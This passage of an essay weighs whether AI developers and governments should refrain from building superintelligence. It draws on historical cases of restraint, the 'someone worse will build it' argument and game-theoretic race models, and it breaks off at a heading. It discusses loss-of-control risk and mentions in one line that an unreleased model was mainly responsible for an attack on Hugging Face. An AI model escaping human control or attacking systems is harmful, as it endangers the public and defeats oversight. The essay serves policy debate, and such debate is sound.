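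In November 2025, OpenAI said nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without robust methods to align and control it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*. That standard would still have let a company build such a system without deploying it. In September 2026, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not even train a system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On November 30, he and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

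Two of the three people who wrote the 2023 post therefore now describe never building superintelligence as an acceptable outcome, and in some circumstances the right one. They also treat how far it should exceed human intelligence as a question for society, and no longer write as if the technology had settled the matter. In a post on X that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduced in full, Altman said wanting limits on superintelligence was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

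OpenAI still considers it imperative to build smarter AI. When Altman endorsed pacing in September, he wrote that "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He and Brockman did not withdraw any of their four reasons. They also did not say who would judge whether a system surrendered human control, so for now OpenAI would presumably judge its own systems.

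Strictly speaking, the two statements are compatible, because in 2023 OpenAI was describing what the world could prevent and in 2026 what it would prefer. A company can sincerely prefer that nobody build superintelligence and still think somebody will. Altman and Brockman write that they often make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, which suggests that their old worry remains. But OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what it calls "a real competitive cost", so it can evidently stop for a while when it thinks it must.

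### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that restraint is ordinary. She lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering, genetically modified food and many kinds of medical research. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks the economic pressure to develop useful things is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939.

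The research group AI Impacts has looked for the most demanding kind of case. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harms that would mainly have fallen on others. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises the results:

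- Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented the research needed to find out.
- Many countries have blocked or limited nuclear power, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year. Safety oversight in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
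- Researchers could have tested COVID-19 vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have brought the vaccines into use more than a month earlier. They held no such trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

These cases show that people can resist very large benefits, but the benefits would have been spread across society. A vaccine company could not have collected most of the value of ending the pandemic a month sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that anyone was strongly tempted, and expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily. The cases also don't show that restraint is wise, because if AI Impacts is right about nuclear power, some of this caution killed people.

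Social norms accounted for much of the restraint, especially when regulators backed them up. Regulators get blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to refuse approval. Limits on use also slowed development, because engineers had fewer chances to make reactors cheaper and safer. That effect may be weaker for AI, since a company can make progress with models it never releases. One such model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

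Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has listed about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more investigation. The five below all come from biology, where people have tried to limit whole lines of research or classes of weapon.

| Case | What people gave up | Temptation | Who enforced the limit | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some gene-splicing experiments, for about seven months | Strong for scientists, with little industry yet | Scientists, then the bodies that funded them | Yes, until scientists replaced it with safety rules |
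| Biological weapons, since 1975 | A whole class of weapon | Moderate for states with nuclear weapons | Governments, without inspectors | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, but most members seem to have complied |
| Human reproductive cloning, since 1997 | Cloned children | Weak | National laws, regulators and stigma | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Heritable gene editing, since 2015 | Children with edited genes | Moderate and growing | National laws, courts, funders and other scientists | One scientist broke it, and three children resulted |
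| Mirror life, since 2024 | Bacteria made of mirror-image molecules | Weak so far | Scientists and funders | So far, but nobody can build them yet |

#### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut, but he held off when colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules that matched the precautions to the danger. The group still ruled out some experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned the group's recommendations into conditions for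 funding in 1976.

Scientists seem to have respected the pause, even though they were competing for discoveries that could win Nobel Prizes. The rules that followed worked less well, and in 1977 a team in San Francisco admitted using genetic material before officials had certified it. The feared epidemics never happened, officials relaxed the rules within a few years, and bacteria with a human gene were producing insulin for patients by 1982. The delay did little harm, but Berg and his colleagues gave up only a few experiments for seven months, so their success is better evidence for a short pause than for a moratorium lasting decades.

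#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and nearly every country has since joined. The United States had already given up its germ weapons in 1969, when President Nixon concluded that it did not need them alongside its nuclear weapons. A nuclear power had only a modest incentive to keep germ weapons, because they are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect the attacker's own side.

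The Soviet Union helped bring the treaty into force and then secretly enlarged its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

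This is the worst precedent for premise (4). A leading party to a treaty cheated for most of two decades, with no inspectors to catch it. AI Impacts cites the case as the best example of a government doing in secret what almost everyone considers wrong. Still, the treaty probably strengthened the norm against such weapons elsewhere, and no country today openly claims a right to have them.

#### Human cloning

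Scottish researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then outlawed cloning human babies, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. No US federal law specifically forbids it, but regulators claim authority over it, and a doctor who tried it could expect to lose his career. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never provided proof.

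The technology has moved closer since then. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, and others have cloned human embryos for research. Almost thirty years of restraint without a binding world treaty is impressive, but few people want a cloned child, most animal clones die before or soon after birth, and no country would become richer or stronger by cloning. Grace thinks cloning and genetic modification are a better example of restraint than this suggests, because countries could use them to become more competitive and have barely tried. On cloning, Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument, because the advantage would be decades away and most governments care about the next few years.

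#### Heritable gene editing

The gene-editing tool CRISPR made it possible to alter an embryo's DNA in ways that the child would pass on. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to do this in patients until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. The Statement on Superintelligence sets similar conditions.

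In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Other scientists condemned him, partly because doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of HIV-positive fathers. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime.

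He Jiankui's case shows that one determined person can break a limit that nearly everyone else accepts. Several American scientists knew about his plans or the pregnancy but raised no public alarm. But China, the country that critics of restraint most often expect to ignore such limits, punished him within about a year, and nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. The limit may soon face a harder test, since start-ups in the United States began raising money in 2025 to study embryo editing.

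#### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. Scientists might eventually build bacteria with all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against them. The viruses and microbes that normally control bacteria might also fail to control these.

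The scientists thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to create them, and that funders refuse to pay for the work, unless strong evidence appeared that it would be safe. This applies premise (2)'s burden of proof before the technology exists. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave it up.

The scientists who warned against making mirror cells gave up relatively little. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell. The warning is also too recent to show whether anyone would heed it when they were close to making one.

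### How superintelligence compares

None of these limits threatened a large existing industry. In 1974 companies had barely begun to make money from gene splicing, and nobody sells mirror bacteria. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares Asilomar with the situation of Anthropic and OpenAI, which it says are competing ahead of stock-market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It observes that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but "commercial rivals rarely hold back", and gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

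Grace would reply that much of the expected profit is imaginary if superintelligence is as dangerous as many people fear, because nobody would be alive to spend it. People do not usually need a treaty to stop them from building a machine that would harm them. This is a good answer to someone who is certain of disaster, but it is less effective with an executive who thinks the risk is 10%, or who expects to sell many profitable models before reaching the dangerous one. A biologist could stop well short of mirror bacteria without losing much, but an AI company earns more with each step towards superintelligence.

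More encouragingly, only a few companies can train frontier models, because the chips and electricity cost so much, whereas a single scientist with a modest team edited human embryos. Heninger argues in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that it is much easier to prevent people from inventing something than from copying it. Invention needs capital, educated people and the prospect of future profit, and countries that ignore international norms rarely attract all of these. If he is right, governments have a better chance of stopping the first superintelligence than later ones. That chance will shrink if costs keep falling, as OpenAI in 2023 expected them to.

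Violations might be easier to detect than with germ weapons, whose laboratories can look like vaccine factories. Officials can find a large data centre because it needs a great deal of power, but working out what it is doing is harder. AI Impacts points out that someone building a nuclear plant reveals what they are doing early, while a data centre training a powerful AI may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine.

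A limit on superintelligence would also have to work better than these limits did. Nuclear accidents have mostly harmed the regions around them, so twice as many plants mean roughly twice the risk. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system could endanger everyone, in which case limits as successful as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate. One scientist defied the limit on gene editing, and three children were born with edited genes. A single violation of a limit on superintelligence could kill everyone.

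The greatest difference may be how far people agree about the danger. The scientists best able to build mirror bacteria were among those who warned against them, and hardly anyone argued that the world needed them. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would be catastrophic, and many of those who think it might be are working towards it anyway. AI Impacts found that scientists have the most influence while a technology is young. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the silence in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. AI is past that early stage, because thousands of people have already built careers on it.

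Opinion can still change quickly after an accident. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and a disaster caused by AI could do more for restraint than written arguments can. But nobody can count on the public to draw a particular lesson from it. AI Impacts thinks Chernobyl was a good reason to design reactors responsibly, but that much of the public took it as a reason to have none.

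## Replaceability: "if we do not build it, someone worse will"

An engineer may believe that all developers could stop together, yet see no point in stopping alone. If she resigns, her company will hire someone else, perhaps someone less careful. Companies say the same about their competitors, and governments about rival states. This is the replaceability argument, and it challenges premise (5), that the conduct of rivals does not remove the duty to hold back. Some proponents claim only that refusing to build changes nothing, while others claim that it makes things worse.

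### George and the keener chemist

In a 1973 book published with J. J. C. Smart, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a chemist in poor health who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His wife has to work instead, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man answers that if George refuses, the laboratory will still be there, and the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

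A consequentialist judges an act by comparing its results with those of the alternatives. If George refuses the job, the weapons research will go faster than if he accepts, and his children will suffer. A utilitarian, who is a consequentialist who judges results by well-being, will therefore tell him to take it.

This reasoning relies on what Williams calls negative responsibility. FIU's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* explains that under this doctrine, if George knows that refusing to act will lead to a worse result, he is as responsible for that result as if he had caused it himself. Williams objects that this leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. George's opposition to chemical warfare is one of the commitments that make him who he is, and a utilitarian asks him to set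 it aside because a stranger is keen on the work. Williams thinks someone who is always ready to set aside such commitments has lost his integrity.

Williams did not think people should always put their integrity first. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty villagers shot, but offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim probably should. The villagers are begging Jim to accept, so he has the agreement of the people he might shoot, whereas no AI company has the agreement of the people its work might kill.

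Complicity is a separate reason to resist the argument. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are accountable for it, even if it would have happened without them. A getaway driver can't excuse himself on the grounds that the gang had another driver. On this view, someone who helps to build superintelligence before anyone has met the conditions in premise (2) shares responsibility for the danger, even if someone else would have taken her job. But taking part in a wrong can sometimes be justified. For example, someone might be right to join a brutal police force to warn the people it plans to arrest, provided that she does warn them.

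### What difference one person makes

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, took the consequentialist side. He accepted that if refusing a job really changes nothing, the job's bad consequences are no reason to refuse it. But he thought people were much too quick to believe that their own refusal would change nothing. If "someone else will do it" were a good excuse whenever it was true, it would also excuse hired killers and torturers, since someone else will always take those jobs too.

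People often confuse making no difference with making a very small one. Glover imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, so no villager can notice any single bandit's theft. The villagers still lose their lunches. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

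Suppose that 5,000 researchers together raise the risk of human extinction by five percentage points. Each researcher's share is a thousandth of a percentage point, which amounts to 83,000 expected deaths with 8.3 billion people alive. This answers a researcher who says her part is too small to matter, though she can still reply that if she left, her replacement would add the same risk.

A common response to someone who defends taking a job on these grounds is to ask what would happen if everybody took such jobs. Glover thinks this objection fails. The person is, accurately described, "taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take", and if everyone in that position did the same, the result would be no different. He adds that ignoring what others will actually do can be disastrous. A state that asked only what would happen if every state disarmed might disarm alone and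 be destroyed.

Glover finds it more promising to look at the side effects of taking the job. A chemist who turns down weapons work can spend those years on something useful that the other applicants might never have done. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research, and if he later campaigns against it, he will look like a hypocrite. If he plans to work slowly on purpose, as George might, years of deceiving his employer may change him. Refusing on principle has the opposite influence on colleagues. Glover writes that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

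Some of these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls them spirals. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. Resignations might work the same way, each making the next a little easier, but nobody can say in advance how many would start a spiral.

If the side effects are too weak, Glover thinks the chemist should take the job. He rejects the view that people may let a wrong happen as long as they do not commit it themselves, because it puts their own moral purity above the interests of those who will suffer. He adds that when the excuse is sound, it may be better not to publicise it. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's summary of his essay, attributes this to a worry that people would use the same excuse to rationalise terrible behaviour. AI developers have not followed this advice. A company that says publicly that it has to build because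 others will gives those others the same reason to continue.

### Rotblat and Coxon

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German atomic bomb. In a passage quoted in Miller's *Leaving Manhatten project* (2005), he says he convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He also says he never wanted anyone to use it, even against the Germans. According to an interview in *Joseph Rotblat: a man of conscience in the nuclear age*, he had doubts while he was on the project but stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut.

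In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Towards the end of that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb. He wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that the whole purpose of his being at Los Alamos had then ceased to exist, so he asked to leave. When James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, passed on the request, the intelligence chief showed him a file accusing Rotblat of spying. The chief later conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

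In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Many others had joined for the same reason as Rotblat. Some told him that they stayed to find out whether the calculations were right, or because the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists on the project had no scruples about it.

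Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge and ability. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* reports that he left before his stock options vested and that his posts drew more than 100 million views. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In a thread quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, he said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk". He called this a "hubristic gamble" and asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

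Rotblat accepted the argument that a dangerous rival justified the work, and left when it stopped applying to him. Coxon could not give that reason, because Anthropic's rivals were still racing. He had to either reject the argument or believe that the companies had a better option than racing. He seems to have believed the second, since Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him as optimistic about coordination. He thought, though, that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

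Neither resignation seems to have slowed the work much. The United States tested its bomb seven months after Rotblat sailed, and Anthropic could presumably replace one pretraining researcher. But Rotblat's silence prevented almost all the side effects that Glover describes, whereas Coxon's colleagues could read his reasons and answer them. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei called for pacing the same month, but his stated reasons were faster AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face, so there is no good evidence that Coxon changed the company's course.

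If every worried researcher followed Coxon, the people left building frontier AI would be the least worried. This is a serious objection to resigning, but it applies more to some jobs than to others. A safety researcher does good by working well, and an indifferent replacement might miss something important. Pretraining work mainly makes models more capable, so a worried person doing it brings superintelligence closer about as fast as anyone else of equal skill. She could help by arguing for caution inside the company, if it listens.

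Rotblat was not sure he had learned enough to act differently in a similar situation. *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the lesson from his story that people should write down what would make them leave a project before they join it. If they wait until they are absorbed in the work, they may find new reasons to stay, as some of his colleagues did.

### The race to the top

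Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, defend starting another frontier company by comparing the world with Anthropic to the world without it. In his two essays on pacing, Amodei argues that because many developers can build powerful AI, a careful one can make the whole industry safer than it would otherwise be. He argues that if Anthropic stayed out, people would either lose AI's benefits or find the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

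Amodei calls his method the race to the top. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its detailed risk reports help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people, which puts pressure on other companies to match them. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of one of these practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies nearly always take much more interest in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

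If Amodei is right about recruitment, individual researchers are less replaceable than many of them think. A company that changes its practices because a few candidates went elsewhere would probably also notice if a few researchers refused to work on superintelligence.

Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that this approach works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has tried, imperfectly, to manage this tension for six years, and has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead to do so.

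The acceleration is an important difference between Anthropic and George. George would fill an existing post, so the laboratory has the same number of chemists whether or not he accepts. Anthropic joined OpenAI and Google rather than replacing either, which added another frontier company with its own researchers, investors and demand for chips. It can reduce the danger only by building superintelligence first or by changing what the others do.

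Zvi Mowshowitz replies in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it leads other companies to do both. He thinks this is a poor deal because even Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can run the race to the top from second place. He finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how the company would discover that it could not. Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that safe AI is impossible, but unlike Rotblat's condition for staying, this condition does not depend on a fact that someone else could report to him.

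Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone joined. If Amodei said yes, his objection to stopping would be entirely about rivals, and an agreement among all of them would remove it. If he said no, as Mowshowitz expects, he would have to defend building on its merits, and the replaceability argument would be irrelevant.

Critics also worry about the example Anthropic sets. Williams thought George's choice too private to influence others much, but founding an AI company is very public. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira as saying of Anthropic, "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who was debating him, thinks the company is well placed to work on safety but should approach governments differently, because "it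 would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence. A company can consistently hold that view and keep building, as long as it really would stop when the others did.

OpenAI began with this argument before Anthropic did. In a May 2015 email that later came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Altman may have been right about Google, and Anthropic's founders may have been right about OpenAI, but each time they acted on the argument, they added another competitor.

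### When entering the race makes it safer

Whether a careful company reduces the danger by entering depends on numbers that nobody has measured, but an invented example shows how they combine. Suppose that without the company, a rival will build superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe. The company has a 30% chance of getting there first, in which case the risk would be half as great. If it enters, the total risk is

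0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%,

which is three percentage points lower than before.

But the company's entry also speeds up the field. Suppose everyone loses a year in which they could have done safety work, written laws and improved their defences. If that year would have cut the risk by 4 percentage points, the total rises to 21% and the company has made things worse. If it would have cut the risk by only 2 points, the total is 19% and the company has made things better.

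The company's influence on its rivals could change this result in either direction. The table adds one case in which the race to the top lowers the rivals' risk from 20% to 18%, and another in which extra competition makes them hurry and raises it to 22%. Both cases are compared with the 20% risk if the company had stayed out.

| Effect on rivals | Total risk if the lost year was worth 2 points | Total risk if it was worth 4 points |
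|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 21% |
| They become more careful | 17.6% | 19.6% |
| They become less careful | 20.4% | 22.4% |

A small effect on rivals is therefore enough to decide the matter, so the argument depends heavily on whether Amodei is right about the race to the top. But he also believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, which counts against entering, because a company that uses up such a year does a lot of damage. He could answer that time was worth much less when Anthropic started, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them. That might justify founding the company, but it would be a poor reason to stay at the front now.

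Suppose a company followed Mowshowitz's suggestion of racing from second place, slightly behind the leader. Suppose also that it had a 10% chance of being first and brought superintelligence forward by only two months. Its greater care would remove 1 percentage point of risk, while the lost time, at 4 points a year, would add about two thirds of a point. The total risk would be about 19.7%, slightly lower than if the company stayed out and clearly lower than if it raced for the lead. The advantage would be larger if the company kept most of its influence over safety practices in second place.

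These calculations are easy to abuse because the company chooses the inputs. Its founders tend to overestimate how careful they are compared with everyone else, and several companies can each believe they are the careful one. Outsiders could check some of the estimates, such as how quickly rivals copy each other's capabilities and safety practices.

Even if an honest calculation came out in the company's favour, the company would still lack the consent that premise (2) requires. People facing a 20% risk might well prefer 19%, if those were the only choices. But they would presumably prefer a halt by every developer to either, and a company that claims to act on their behalf should press for such a halt and commit to joining it, even if rivals make it less harmful for a careful company to build than to abstain.

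### The authoritarian rival

Governments can make this argument with higher stakes. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and Anthropic, in a paper on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028, says democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern AI. A dictatorship with superintelligence might be able to watch all its citizens, defeat any army and stay in power permanently. That harm would also be grave and irreversible, so people who care about premise (2) cannot dismiss it.

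Michael Walzer's doctrine of "supreme emergency" is a useful test of the replaceability argument, because he developed it for governments that want to break a moral rule to survive. *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (Bellamy, 2004) explains and criticises the doctrine. Walzer holds that armies may not deliberately attack civilians unless two conditions hold. The danger must be so imminent that leaders have no other means of meeting it, and it must be unusual and horrifying, such as a large-scale massacre. He thinks Britain met both conditions when it bombed German cities between 1940 and 1942, while it seemed to face Hitler alone.

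A state that races to build superintelligence would not be trying to kill anyone, so it may need less of an excuse than a state that bombs civilians. But for Walzer, soldiers must not only avoid intending to kill civilians but also try to protect them, even at some risk to their own lives. A racing state would similarly have to accept some danger to itself to reduce the danger to everyone else. The people it endangered would include its own citizens and those of countries outside the race.

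Some critics doubt that an authoritarian China with AGI would threaten other countries. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, points out that authoritarianism describes how a country governs itself and does not make it a threat to others. It also notes that Amodei himself expects China's own people to suffer most from AI-enabled repression. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says the advantages China would supposedly gain by reaching AGI first are "unspecified". These are fair complaints about the evidence, but not decisive ones. Permanent repression of 1.4 billion people would be horrifying even if it never spread beyond China, and a government's past restraint may be a poor guide to what it would do with overwhelming power.

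The claim that the danger is imminent is harder to defend. Walzer requires a present danger and says fear of a future one is not enough. Anthropic says in its own paper that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that they now mostly need to avoid squandering it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei understates the American lead and that the worry about China is manageable. Amodei warned in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a Chinese company had come close to the best American models in some respects at lower cost, so a lead in chips may not mean an equally long lead in models. Even so, a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to proceed more cautiously.

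A defender of racing could reply that superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage within weeks, so a government that waited until the danger was imminent would have waited too long. People make the same argument for attacking a growing power before it becomes too strong. Walzer explains in *Just and Unjust Wars* why such wars make people uneasy. We don't want to fight until someone threatens us, "because only then can we rightly fight". The argument for acting early is stronger for superintelligence than for most weapons, because a government that waits too long may not get a second chance to respond. But it supports watching a rival closely and keeping the ability to respond, which a government can do without racing to build superintelligence.

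Racing would also have to be the only way to avert the danger. Bellamy thinks governments always have better alternatives to killing civilians, and that even Walzer's main example relies on fictions, since Britain had much help from the Commonwealth in 1940 and could have used its bombers in other ways. Amodei himself proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and negotiating with its government over safety as alternatives to an all-out race. Racing could even help China, because its companies might copy or steal what American ones had built. It could also convince the Chinese government that it had to hurry.

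Even if racing made an American victory more likely, winning would not help if the winner could not control what it had built. Suppose that without a race, the United States has a 70% chance of being first, China has a 30% chance, and whoever wins has a 10% chance of losing control and killing everyone. Racing raises America's chance to 90% but doubles the risk to 20% because everyone is less careful. The probability that China ends up with a superintelligence it controls then falls 19 points, from 27% to 8%, while the probability that everyone dies rises 10 points. Racing is worthwhile only if Chinese control would be more than 10/19, or just over half, as bad as the death of everyone. People might accept that if they expect a permanent and brutal world tyranny, but they should not if they expect a regime that people could live under and might eventually reform.

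Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether a country's enemies could also invoke the supreme emergency exception. If they can, China could say that an American superintelligence would threaten its survival, and each country's attempt to escape its own emergency would create one for the other. Limiting the exception to democracies would avoid this in theory, but the Chinese government would hardly accept it.

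An emergency also ends. Walzer thought Britain lost its excuse for bombing cities in 1942, after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Germany had begun to lose battles, but the British kept bombing cities until 1945.

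## How competition reduces caution: the models

Two governments can both want to go slowly and still end up racing, because each has to choose without knowing what the other will do. The result is a race to the bottom, in which each party cuts caution to keep up with the others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this happens and what might stop it. This bears on premise (4), because holding back is much easier when it serves each party's own interest, and on premise (5), because people who say their rivals leave them no choice are making a claim about which game they are playing.

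### Two games that are easy to confuse

Suppose two rival countries can each build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each scores 0. If one country builds it first and keeps control of it, that country gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If the first country loses control, both lose 90. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. The set-up comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, but the numbers are invented.

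With a 5% chance of losing control, a country that builds alone has an expected score of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, while its paused rival has an expected score of −14. If both build, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, so each has an expected score of −4.5. Country A's score comes first in each cell.

| Risk of 5% | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
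| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by building whether or not B builds, since 5 is better than 0 and −4.5 is better than −14. B is in the same position, so both build and get −4.5, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither built.

If the chance of losing control is 20% and nothing else changes, the scores are:

| Risk of 20% | B pauses | B builds |
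|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A should still build if B builds, because −18 is better than −26. But if B pauses, A should pause too, because building alone now has an expected score of −10. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Both pausing and both building are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. Both countries prefer the equilibrium in which they pause, but either will build if it expects the other to.

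The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a country that was certain its rival had paused would have even more reason to build. A treaty would need to enforce the pause with a penalty worth more than 5 for any country that built while the other paused. In the assurance game, neither country wants to build if the other pauses, so the treaty mainly has to let each country verify that the other has paused.

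The checks needn't be perfect. At a 20% risk, A should pause if it is more than 44% confident that B is pausing. The required confidence falls to 11% at a 50% risk and rises to about 90% at an 11% risk. It also depends on how much a country fears losing. If coming second meant a loss of 30 instead of 10, A would need to be 62% confident that B is pausing at a 20% risk.

With gain G, loss L and risk p as before, a country that builds while its rival pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − p)G − pL. This is the expected good of building, except that it leaves out what the rival would lose. Once p exceeds G/(G + L), or 10% with these numbers, this payoff falls below zero and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

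Many people who favour racing describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, expects any arms control agreement to be unstable because each side would be strongly tempted to break out of it. Hunter Ash, also quoted there, points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that pauses therefore can't retaliate after its rival has succeeded. He concludes that deterrence would fail unless the risk of disaster were well above 50%.

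Ash is right that the loser could not retaliate, but his 50% figure holds only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a risk of 1%. One commenter on the post replied that winning could be worth far more than that ratio implies to a leader who hoped to escape old age. For such a leader, winning might be nearly as good as disaster is bad, and the game could remain a prisoner's dilemma even at quite a high risk.

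### When the countries choose repeatedly

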